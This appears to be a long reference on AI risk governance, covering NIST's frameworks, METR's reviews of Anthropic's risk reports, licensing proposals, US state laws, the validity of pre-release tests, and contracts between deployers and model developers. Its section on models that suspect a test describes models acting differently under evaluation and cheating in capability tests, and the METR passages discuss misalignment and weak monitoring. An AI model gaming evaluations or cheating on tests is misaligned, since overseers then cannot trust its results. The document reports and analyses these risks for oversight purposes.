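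Before release, the developer makes a go/no-go decision based on the high-priority steps, and it should have made similar decisions before earlier major investments. The profile recommends increasing a model's size, data or computing power in stages, with red-teaming and other tests after each increase. The developer records which safeguards it considered and why it chose the ones it used, and publishes much of this. It can withhold details of security weaknesses, especially if auditors can see them. A developer that plans to let people download the model should start with a staged release, because it cannot shut down copies that other people run.

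The profile gives developers common wording but few common numbers. One company could read "substantial probability" as 1% and another as 20%, and both could say they follow the profile. GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order*, written after the 2023 order, recommended a way to narrow this gap. Developers would identify in advance the test results that would indicate an unacceptable risk unless they added safeguards, and would produce quantitative or semi-quantitative risk estimates for major decisions such as releases. An outsider could then compare a result with a commitment made before the test. However, the developer would still write the commitment. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as "soft law" that regulators can draw on when writing binding rules.

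A companion profile covers AI agents, which version 1.1 had left for future work. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the Berkeley centre published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. The profile starts from the view that model-centred guidance is inadequate for systems that make decisions independently and set their own sub-goals.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

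Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets its own risk thresholds and publishes reports on whether its models have reached them. In 2026 it let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, review parts of these reports. The reviews concern catastrophic risks rather than wrong answers about bills, but they show how much an outside check can add to a company's own assessment.

Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

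In October, METR assessed Anthropic's later claim that misalignment, where models pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

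Their disagreement with Anthropic's reasoning matters more than their agreement with its verdict, because the reason a model is safe may not apply to its successor. Working safeguards may keep the successor safe too, but if the current model is safe because it cannot do much harm, a more capable successor needs a new argument.

A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and covered Anthropic's August report. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, in this case from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes updates to the company's thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such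 updates may be sensible, but they mean that the company can change its thresholds as well as assess how close its models are to them.

The reviewers' independence had limits. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. For the November work, METR saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on evidence they could not see. METR also had no power to delay a model.

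### Permission to deploy

A licensing authority would have the power to set risk limits from outside the organisation. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) argues that none of NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act, ISO standards or audits establishes whether a particular system may operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. Aircraft need airworthiness certificates and medicines need approval, but a hospital can deploy an AI system with little more than its vendor's assurances.

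Saparning's proposal applies to deployments, not to models in general. An application describes the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of human supervisors, the means of stopping it and the intended use. An assessor gives the deployment five scores from 0 to 100:

- risk: the probability and severity of harm;
- alignment: how well its behaviour fits human goals, professional norms and the law;
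- externality: effects on third parties, such as discrimination or lost jobs;
- control: how reliably people can override or stop it;
- auditability: how complete and trustworthy its records are.

In high-risk fields, every score has to reach a threshold set by the jurisdiction. Suppose a hospital wants an LLM to write discharge instructions and send them to patients. The threshold is 70, and the system scores 88, 91, 84, 52 and 90. The 52 is for control, because nobody can recall a message once a patient has read it. The authority refuses permission because of that score, even though the average is 81. The hospital could reapply with a version that holds each message until a nurse approves it. It would have had no reason to make that change if only the average had to reach 70.

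An approved deployment gets a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date. The authority can suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, or if the system changes beyond its approved scope. Saparning expects insurers to do most of the enforcement by refusing to cover systems without a certificate. The plan begins with insurers in 2026–2027, moves to legislation in 2027–2029 and ends with international recognition. The paper reports no trial of the scores.

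The formula contains a basic error. Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm and the externality score as the size of the effects on third parties, yet both must be above a minimum. If the formula is taken literally, the hospital could improve its chances by making the system more dangerous. Reversing the two scales would fix this. A trial on even one real system would probably have exposed the problem.

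Requiring five passes also makes good systems more likely to fail. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error has to exceed the threshold. If a system is good enough on all five measures and has a 90% chance of passing each test, it will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), assuming the results are independent. For a 90% chance overall, it would need about a 98% chance of passing each test, which requires much more evidence. There is also no agreed test that scores alignment out of 100.

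To deter fraud, the proposal stores a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) of every document. Saparning claims that this exposes fake audits. The hash would reveal that a vendor had changed a test log after submission, but a log that the vendor invented beforehand would still have a valid hash, so the authority would need to repeat some of the tests itself.

### The comparison with aviation

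Saparning is right that aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, and that no AI authority has a comparable general power over deployments. But the comparison leaves out the calculations that make an airworthiness certificate informative. For large passenger aircraft, US regulators expect a catastrophic failure of any system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't show this by test flights alone, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts and the use of independent backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

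LLMs do not allow this kind of calculation. A deployer can have a second model check the first, but the two have probably learned from similar text and may make the same mistakes. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 question in 10,000. If the second model misses half of the first one's errors, wrong answers will get through on 1 question in 200. An AI certificate issued today would therefore rest on much weaker evidence than an aircraft's.

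The paper also wrongly states that aviation regulators "do not ask airlines to map risk". US airlines must run safety management systems, in which they identify hazards, assess the risks and monitor their safeguards, much as NIST's framework recommends. Certification supplements this work.

An external risk limit offers little protection if the organisation it restrains also checks compliance. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and congressional investigators criticised the regulator for delegating too much of the certification work to the company. Saparning presents Boeing's role in certification as a commercial advantage that an AI certification company could copy, but Boeing's history is a better argument for keeping certification independent of manufacturers.

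Insurers would be imperfect enforcers too. They base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, which may differ from the harm that people suffer. A family that loses a month of food assistance because of wrong advice may never sue, in which case the error costs the insurer nothing. Insurance would work better for the hospital, where injured patients bring claims.

### State laws that refer to NIST's documents

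Lawmakers have tried giving NIST's voluntary framework legal consequences without creating a licence. Dhiman notes that Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI made the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 a basis for an affirmative defence. A company that broke the law could defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected the violation and otherwise followed either document.

This gave companies a strong reason to adopt the framework, but NIST did not write it as a legal test. A company that had properly documented a very loose risk tolerance under MAP 1.5 could argue that it had followed the framework. The court would then have to decide what tolerance was reasonable or accept the company's own.

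Courts never got to test this in Colorado. The AI company xAI challenged the act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The new law moves away from broad governance duties and impact assessments towards disclosure, correction of data and human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). A guide by the compliance company GLACIS concludes that following NIST's framework is no longer a defence written into state law.

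The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when automated technology materially influences an important decision about a person, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. For example, a letting agency that uses an LLM to rank applicants for a flat must tell them that it uses such a system. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and request a human review. The agency must keep the relevant records for at least three years. These duties do not apply if the LLM only summarises the applications, without any score, ranking or recommendation that influences the choice.

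The law requires human reviewers to have training, the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. They must also look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the system. But the agency has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives it some discretion to refuse. The attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it.

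The new law sets no maximum error rate, so an agency could run an inaccurate system and still comply if it provided the required notices and reviews. But Holland & Knight point out that the law voids contract clauses that would make another party pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the detailed rules on the 26th.

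Texas took an approach closer to Colorado's original one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force from January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. The Profile's suggested actions are all voluntary, so it is unclear how many a company would have to take to comply substantially. Because the Act refers to the latest version, NIST can change the conditions of the defence by revising its guidance.

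### Federal agencies and Congress

The federal government can impose limits on its own agencies without a new law. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes M-24-10, a 2024 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Before deploying a system that affected people's rights or safety, agencies had to assess it in line with NIST's framework, and they had to monitor it afterwards. The office replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps a list of minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. Agencies must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these requirements, unless they have a waiver.

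Canada goes further in fixing the tiers. Before its federal departments automate decisions about people, they complete a questionnaire that, by Irigoyen and colleagues' count, has 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards. The answers place the system on one of four levels. The lowest requires basic documentation, while the highest requires outside peer review, a means for people to override the system and yearly recertification. Departments answer the questions about their own projects, but they do not choose the requirements that result. They must also publish the result, and the Treasury Board can suspend projects that ignore the process.

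The main proposals in Congress concern the developers of the most advanced models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

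The bills would leave stronger state laws in place. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described a draft that leaked from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. He doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Approval under the MONITOR Act would also differ from the permission Saparning wants, because a regulator could approve a model for release without examining how the letting agency or the hospital used it.

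### The reply from supporters of voluntary use

Supporters of a voluntary system can point out that a legal limit is useful only if organisations can reliably measure whether they meet it. Suppose a state allowed benefits offices no more than 1 wrong answer in 10,000. To demonstrate that rate, an office would need about 30,000 trials without an error. The county office handles 400 questions a week, so it would need 75 weeks to collect that many from its own work, and its supplier would probably have changed the model by then. A large technology company could afford the test, but the small office would have to give up the assistant or buy the large company's product.

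More access does not necessarily solve the problem. METR had extensive private data from Anthropic and still found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with the power to block a model would face the same uncertainty and, like the energy supplier, need a rule for inconclusive results.

Lawmakers may choose a limit that is easy to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer can calculate that figure before training starts, but it is a rough guide to what the model can do. The same amount of computing also produces more capable models as methods improve.

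Supporters also worry that rules will preserve poor practice. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that best practice for developers is at an early stage, and they planned to update their profile every year. If a legislature had copied their 2025 text into law, it would have required little specific to agents just as companies were starting to use them widely. Organisations might then have spent their safety budgets on the listed steps and neglected newer risks.

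The American record suggests the opposite problem, with rules changing too quickly for anyone to learn whether they worked. Colorado replaced its act before the act took effect, and the Office of Management and Budget replaced its memorandum after about a year. Companies that built a programme around the defence in Colorado's original act lost the legal benefit before they could use it. A statute can avoid some of this instability by setting the duty and leaving the details to a regulator. Under Colorado's new law, for example, the attorney general is to define what an explanation must contain.

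Some outside limits do not depend on a failure rate. A legislature can require notice, an appeal, a record of each decision and a person with the authority to overturn it. It can also forbid an agent from cutting off a household's gas or stopping a benefit payment without human approval. An inspector can check compliance by reading the system's permissions and logs. Such rules would limit the harm from a wrong answer, even though they would not make the assistant more accurate, and the supplier could not relax them after a disappointing test.

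## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

Every procedure described so far relies on tests that staff run before real users depend on the system. The benefits office put 400 old questions to its assistant, the regional bank ran 300 attacks, and a licensing authority would score a hospital's application before the first patient received a message. An auditor can file a pass as finished evidence. A measurement scientist would first ask whether the result holds outside the test, which depends on four conditions:

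- the test measures the property that matters to the organisation;
- the test inputs resemble the ones that users will send;
- the people who use or check the system behave as the testers assumed;
- the model behaves the same way under test and in service.

More trials reduce statistical error, but they do nothing to make these conditions true.

### Construct validity in benchmarks

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. "Safety" and "reasoning" in an LLM cannot be observed directly either, so a tester has to pick a task that stands in for the quality, and the task may be a poor substitute.

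In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers make that choice. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a new LLM benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

| What the paper does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the property it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
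| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concern contested ideas, such as harmlessness. A benchmark might count a refusal to discuss suicide as a success when a crisis charity would count it as a serious failure. Bean and colleagues also warn about questions borrowed from other tests. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score there is weak evidence that a model can handle the awkward figures on a gas bill.

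The percentages are approximate, since reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and researchers may have run checks they did not report. The review covers academic benchmarks, not the tests that deployers write themselves, but many deployers start from public benchmarks. Under Hall and Atherton's templates, a weak benchmark could be the only evidence for releasing a low-risk system.

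*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic checks from psychology. Suppose the energy supplier tries three tests of tariff reading on ten candidate models. If all three measure tariff reading, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). The tariff scores should also correlate less with scores for an unrelated skill, such as polite phrasing, than with each other (discriminant validity). If they correlate just as strongly with politeness, the tests may be measuring little more than each model's general ability.

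A test can pass both checks and still not predict behaviour in use. For a release decision, the supplier needs predictive validity, which it can establish only by comparing test scores with what happens later.

### Scripted tests and ordinary users in NIST's ARIA programme

NIST set up ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) to observe what happens when people use AI under controlled but realistic conditions. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) divides the work into three levels. In model testing, staff send fixed prompts to confirm the capabilities a developer claims. In red-teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an everyday purpose and then fill in a questionnaire.

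*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Its three scenarios used harmless failures to represent more serious risks. A TV guide that revealed spoilers represented the release of confidential information, a meal planner that ignored people's diets represented failures of personalisation such as harmful bias, and a travel planner that invented places or routes represented confabulation. An application broke its rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so refusing every request would not have earned a good score.

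Annotators read the conversations, and NIST combined their judgements with the testers' questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. NIST published results for one application in each scenario. The last column below averages the five items that annotators scored in both the scripted and the field tests.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Field testing, five shared items only |
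|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

NIST warns against comparing the rows, because each has a different application and task. Within individual rows, scripted prompts made the travel planner look less than a third as risky as it did in field testing, and the meal planner more than twice as risky. A deployer therefore could not correct scripted scores by adding a fixed margin.

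*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. The five shared items are evidence against the first explanation, because annotators judged both sets of conversations on them and the field score was still less than half the scripted one. The prompts are a more likely cause. All eight were about one Fourth of July meal of hamburgers and hot dogs, and they included a request for "the more raw, the better". With so few prompts, chance could also explain much of the gap.

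Users missed some problems. In the TV guide's field tests, users' questionnaire answers gave spoilers the lowest possible risk score, but annotators recorded some broken rules. Withheld information may explain part of that difference, because a user would not report it as a spoiler. In one set of 741 judgements, annotators could not decide in 111 whether an application had broken its rules. An organisation that counts complaints, or relies on a single annotator, may therefore miscount its failures even when it tests with real people.

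The pilot is weak evidence for any precise claim. Greenberg and colleagues drew on 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 annotated sessions, and reported scores without margins of error. The field tests were also partly simulated, since NIST told testers to imagine they wanted to plan a meal, and they did not have to use the resulting plan.

Red-teaming and field testing measure different things. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a later exercise in which testers drawn from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot used the Generative AI Profile to judge office software. Skilled attackers are the right people to find a weakness, but their success rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary office workers would run into it.

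ARIA has since moved towards helping others run such evaluations. On 18 September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. The draft AI 200-2 also covers agents, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ARIA is not a certification programme, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out, so companies cannot cite an ARIA pass in place of their own tests.

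### Medical advice with and without the patient

A model can produce the right answer and still fail to convey it to the person who needs it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs or whatever source they would normally use.

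When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who worked with the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A hospital that had tested only the model would have expected nearly three times the success rate that users achieved. Neither medical exam questions nor tests with patients simulated by another LLM predicted this failure. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out a missing symptom.

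Simulated users cost almost nothing and do not get tired, but unlike real patients, they tend to describe their symptoms completely and accept correct advice. A deployer that uses them should check a sample of the results against real people before trusting the rest.

Evidence from live care is more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool, used in 15 Nairobi clinics, that checked clinicians' notes and decisions and warned them of possible errors. Across 39,849 patient visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to ratings by independent physicians. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study and had an interest in a good result.

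The improvement depended on fitting the tool to the clinics' routine and on an active effort to get clinicians to use it. The model's benchmark score would have been the same with or without that effort. The Nairobi study measured the service in use, while the medical-advice study compared test scores with results from a controlled experiment. Neither study compared one system's test results before release with its later performance in use, which would show whether the tests predict that performance.

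The benefits office from earlier in this reference has the same problem with its human reviewers. Its caseworkers missed 20% of the wrong answers in practice interviews, but they knew they were practising and probably checked more carefully than they would at the end of a long day. If they miss 40% in real interviews, wrong advice reaches applicants on about 1 question in 270, and the assistant, which met its limit of 1 in 500 at the 20% miss rate, would no longer meet it. Airports test their screeners during ordinary shifts by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. The office could similarly insert known errors into a few real interviews, provided the software corrects them before the caseworker gives any advice.

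### Model scores and human uplift in a laboratory

The same gap between a model's score and a person's performance affects estimates of misuse. LLMs do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which raises concern about biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people with almost no laboratory experience.

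The researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. One had the internet with LLMs blocked, and the other had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled part of the process of making a virus. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

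Experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group to complete the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and four of the 77 in the LLM group (5.2%) completed them. Anyone who inferred the models' effect from their benchmark scores would probably have overestimated it.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the LLMs more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse. Over the eight weeks, the LLM group came to see the models as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that LLMs would have helped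 them.

The trial had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. Its results are compatible with the LLM group succeeding anywhere from a quarter as often as the internet group to 2.6 times as often, and it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The LLM group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that the LLM group would succeed about 1.4 times as often as the internet group, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

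The result also does not carry over to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Vendors released two new models during the eight-week trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines such problems of method, drawing on interviews with 16 practitioners about the limits of uplift studies. A developer can therefore use a benchmark score as a reason to investigate uplift, but needs a recent trial with people to estimate the size of the effect.

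### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it is being tested, as people do when they are observed. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, during an alignment evaluation, a recent model usually considered whether it was being tested.

If a model considers that it may be in a test, there is less reason to trust the result, even though this does not prove that the model changed its behaviour. Suppose an agent at the energy supplier breaks a rule in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine out of ten tests, the supplier will measure a failure rate of 1%. Another 10,000 trials would narrow the margin of error but still give 1%. Tests could also overstate the failure rate if a model takes risks because it concludes that no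 real customer is involved.

A model that cannot read a tariff table correctly is unlikely to read it better because it suspects it is being tested. Suspicion matters more for conduct that the model can vary, such as whether it obeys a restriction, how hard it works, or whether it uses a permission it was supposed to leave alone. Tests are therefore weakest at detecting the failures that most worry deployers of agents. AISI has also caught models cheating in capability tests, so a good score does not always reflect the skill being tested.

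A deployer can remove the obvious clues that a model is being tested by replaying real conversations with the live system prompt and tools, and by avoiding details such as customers called "Test User" or files with a password on the first line. A replayed chatbot conversation may look the same to the model as the original did. Agents are harder to test this way because the testers would have to build a convincing copy of the company's systems, including years of untidy records, and they could not be sure that they had succeeded.

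Limits outside the model, such as a lookup tool restricted to the logged-in customer's records, avoid the problem because they apply regardless of how the model interprets its situation. The supplier can test them like any other software.

### Decisions that a test before release can support

NIST still lists as an open question how practitioners should interpret and act on benchmarks and field studies, but the evidence so far supports some claims better than others.

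| Claim based on a test before release | Is it justified? |
|---|---|
| The assistant can fail in this way | Yes. One failure that staff can reproduce is enough |
| The new version does better than the old one on these questions | Yes, if staff use the same questions and settings for both |
| The lookup tool refuses other customers' records | Yes, because ordinary software enforces the rule |
| Fewer than 1% of conversations will fail | Provisionally, if the questions come from real traffic and real users take part |
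| Reviewers will catch most of the errors | Only if they did not know which answers were planted |
| A high public benchmark score makes the assistant safe for these customers | No |
| A model that scores well on biology questions will greatly help a novice | No, and a low score would not rule it out for a model that people use with other tools |
| The agent will not take a harmful action that nobody requested | No |

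Test failures are more informative than passes. The bank is right to block a release after one successful attack, because that attack works whether or not the other 299 were realistic. A clean run shows only that these attacks failed on this version. Failure rates still need careful interpretation, since the meal planner did much worse on its script than with people.

A model that recognises an assessor's questions may behave differently in use, so its test score is weak evidence of safe conduct. This makes the items on a control list that check whether a safeguard exists and works mechanically more useful than those that rely on test scores. It also weakens the case for basing licences on scores, such as a threshold of 70 for "alignment". An authority could more safely use tests to refuse an application than to grant one without conditions.

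For the energy supplier, passing the test justifies a small first release with checks by specialists. Before it, the staff should write down the failure rate they expect for each kind of question. If they predict 2% and the specialists find 5% in the first month, the supplier knows that its test was too easy and can look for the reason in the questions, the users or the model. After several releases, it would have a record of how well its tests predict its failures, which no public benchmark can provide.

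## How much a deployer can control in a model it did not build

If the fault is in the model, the energy supplier can't repair it. The supplier rents the model from a developer, never sees the training data and can at most customise the model lightly. It does control the instructions, the documents, the tools and the off switch. Its customers will blame it for a wrong bill, whoever caused the error. Many organisations are in the same position. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control.

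Suppose the supplier has now turned its billing assistant into an agent that can look up accounts, move payment dates and send emails.

### Who does which part of the work

NIST's framework addresses third-party models in three of its categories. GOVERN 6 calls for policies on third-party software and data, and for contingency plans in case a high-risk outside system fails. MAP 4 covers the risks and safeguards of every component, including those from suppliers. MANAGE 3 covers monitoring outside resources after release, and MANAGE 3.2 mentions pre-trained models by name. The categories don't divide the work between the model's developer and its deployer, so the division below is based on what each can see and change.

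| Task | Developer's part | Deployer's part | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Publishes test results, known faults and licence terms | Compares them with its own use, and tests the model on its own questions | GOVERN 6.1, MAP 4.1 |
| Limiting harm | Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and resist attacks | Restricts the tools, the data and the users | MAP 4.2 |
| Changing the version | Gives notice, and keeps the old version running for a time | Repeats its tests and decides when to switch | MANAGE 3.1, MANAGE 3.2 |
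| Watching live use | Looks for misuse and faults across all customers | Looks for wrong answers and actions in its own service | MEASURE 2.4, MANAGE 3.1 |
| Handling an outage | Restores the model | Moves customers to another channel | GOVERN 6.2 |
| Investigating an incident | Explains and corrects the model's behaviour | Stops the harm, supplies records and contacts customers | MANAGE 4.3 |

The developer is solely responsible for only the first half of the second row, and the deployer for only the tools, the permissions and the fallback. They share the rest, and shared tasks are easy to overlook. If the developer tests mainly in English and the supplier assumes that the developer tested every language, nobody may have checked the answers that Polish-speaking customers get. The supplier can prevent this by listing a named person at each company for every shared task.

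A deployer can gain control by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The deployer then decides when the version changes, and its engineers can inspect and retrain the model. But it also takes on hosting, security and the search for misuse that a developer would otherwise carry out across thousands of customers. For a company with a small technical team, these burdens usually outweigh the added control.

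### The dispute over final authority

Wang asks whether the developer or the deployer should make the final decision when an AI system is about to do something consequential.

The case for control by the developer is that it sees dangerous capabilities first, through tests few customers could run, and can withdraw or correct a model for everyone at once. If a new version turned out to be good at breaking into computer systems and each of 10,000 customers decided separately whether to keep using it, the most careless of them would determine the outcome. Central rules would also partly protect the customers of badly run deployers. Wang treats Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the clearest public advocate of strong controls at this level. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued for blocking or reversing the release of models that fail safety standards.

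The case for deployer control rests on local facts that the developer lacks. Wang gives everyday examples of an agent sending a document to an outside partner, changing a live system or granting somebody temporary access. The developer may see the command, but it can't know whether the partner is approved, whether the change falls within an agreed maintenance period, or who is allowed to grant an exception. If a debt adviser asks the energy supplier's agent for a customer's payment history, only the supplier's records can establish whether the customer authorised the adviser.

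Wang proposes splitting authority between developers and deployers. Developers would keep a strong say over release and access to dangerous capabilities, and deployers would decide on concrete actions. Each important action would have its own record covering five checkpoints, from whether the action is admissible to its outcome, so that the evidence is preserved when the model or software changes.

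The split is sensible, but the comparison behind it is weaker than it looks. Wang scores the two sides on six criteria, and the deployer wins five. But Wang also chose the criteria, and two of those five (portability between software systems and a complete record) are things the proposed design was built to provide. Wang reads NIST's framework as strongly favouring deployers, because under the Generative AI Profile each organisation should work from its own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. But the framework doesn't give deployers the power to manage every risk they are asked to manage. For example, it gives the energy supplier no right to see a developer's test results or to keep an old version of the model running.

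Wang also argues that authority should go to whoever bears the consequences. The supplier faces complaints and lawsuits, but a household that misses a payment because of a wrong date bears the loss. The principle would therefore give customers or a regulator some authority too.

The two kinds of authority seldom conflict in daily operation, because each company can block an action but can't force the other to allow it. The developer's model can decline a request, and the supplier can withhold a tool. Problems arise mainly when the developer changes the model, because the supplier's test results then apply to a system that no longer exists.

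### What to ask for before signing

The deployer should first ask for documentation that it can compare with its own use. A test report is informative if it gives the model version, the date, the languages, the tools available to the model and the safeguards that were on. A good score from a version with extra tools, or a low rate of harmful answers from a version with extra filters, may not apply to the service the deployer is buying.

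The contract can then cover what documentation can't:

- a dated model version for a stated period, with at least 90 days' notice before the developer changes or retires it;
- notice of incidents within a fixed number of hours;
- limits on which conversations the developer stores, for how long, and whether it trains on them;
- a duty to preserve records and help with an investigation;
- written permission for the supplier to attack its own assistant in tests, which standard terms may forbid;
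- the names of subcontractors that handle the data.

The clause on incidents has a precedent in ordinary IT purchasing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* recommend contracts that require vendors to report security incidents within a risk-based time frame. For an agent, the supplier should also report harmful actions that the same model took at other customers without being instructed to, since a developer might not class these as security incidents.

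A small company will rarely get to negotiate any of this, but it can compare developers' standard terms and record each missing one in its risk register. Developers may also be disclosing less. Wang reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates their disclosures, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. If a developer won't promise notice of changes, the supplier has a good reason to give the agent fewer permissions, because it won't know when a model change has made its test results out of date.

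### Fixing a version and testing the next one

Hosted models often have two kinds of name. One always points to the newest version, and the other includes a date and stays with one version. The supplier should use the dated name and log the model name returned with each answer.

Even with this in place, the host may alter its filters or the software that runs the model, and the supplier's own staff change the system prompt and the tariff documents. The supplier therefore gives each combination of model, prompt, documents and tools its own release number. It also repeats 50 baseline questions every morning to check for unannounced changes.

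When the developer retires the version, the supplier repeats every test whose result depends on the model:

- the error rate on its private questions;
- the prompt-injection attempts;
- whether the agent picks the right tool, account and date;
- the rate of needless refusals;
- the accuracy of any LLM grader that changes at the same time.

Ordinary software enforces the lookup tool's limits, so they need only a quick check. New features need more attention. Participants in NIST's workshops on monitoring found it hard to keep up with rapid vendor releases and to ensure they could monitor features added to existing products. The supplier can keep any new feature off until somebody has tested it.

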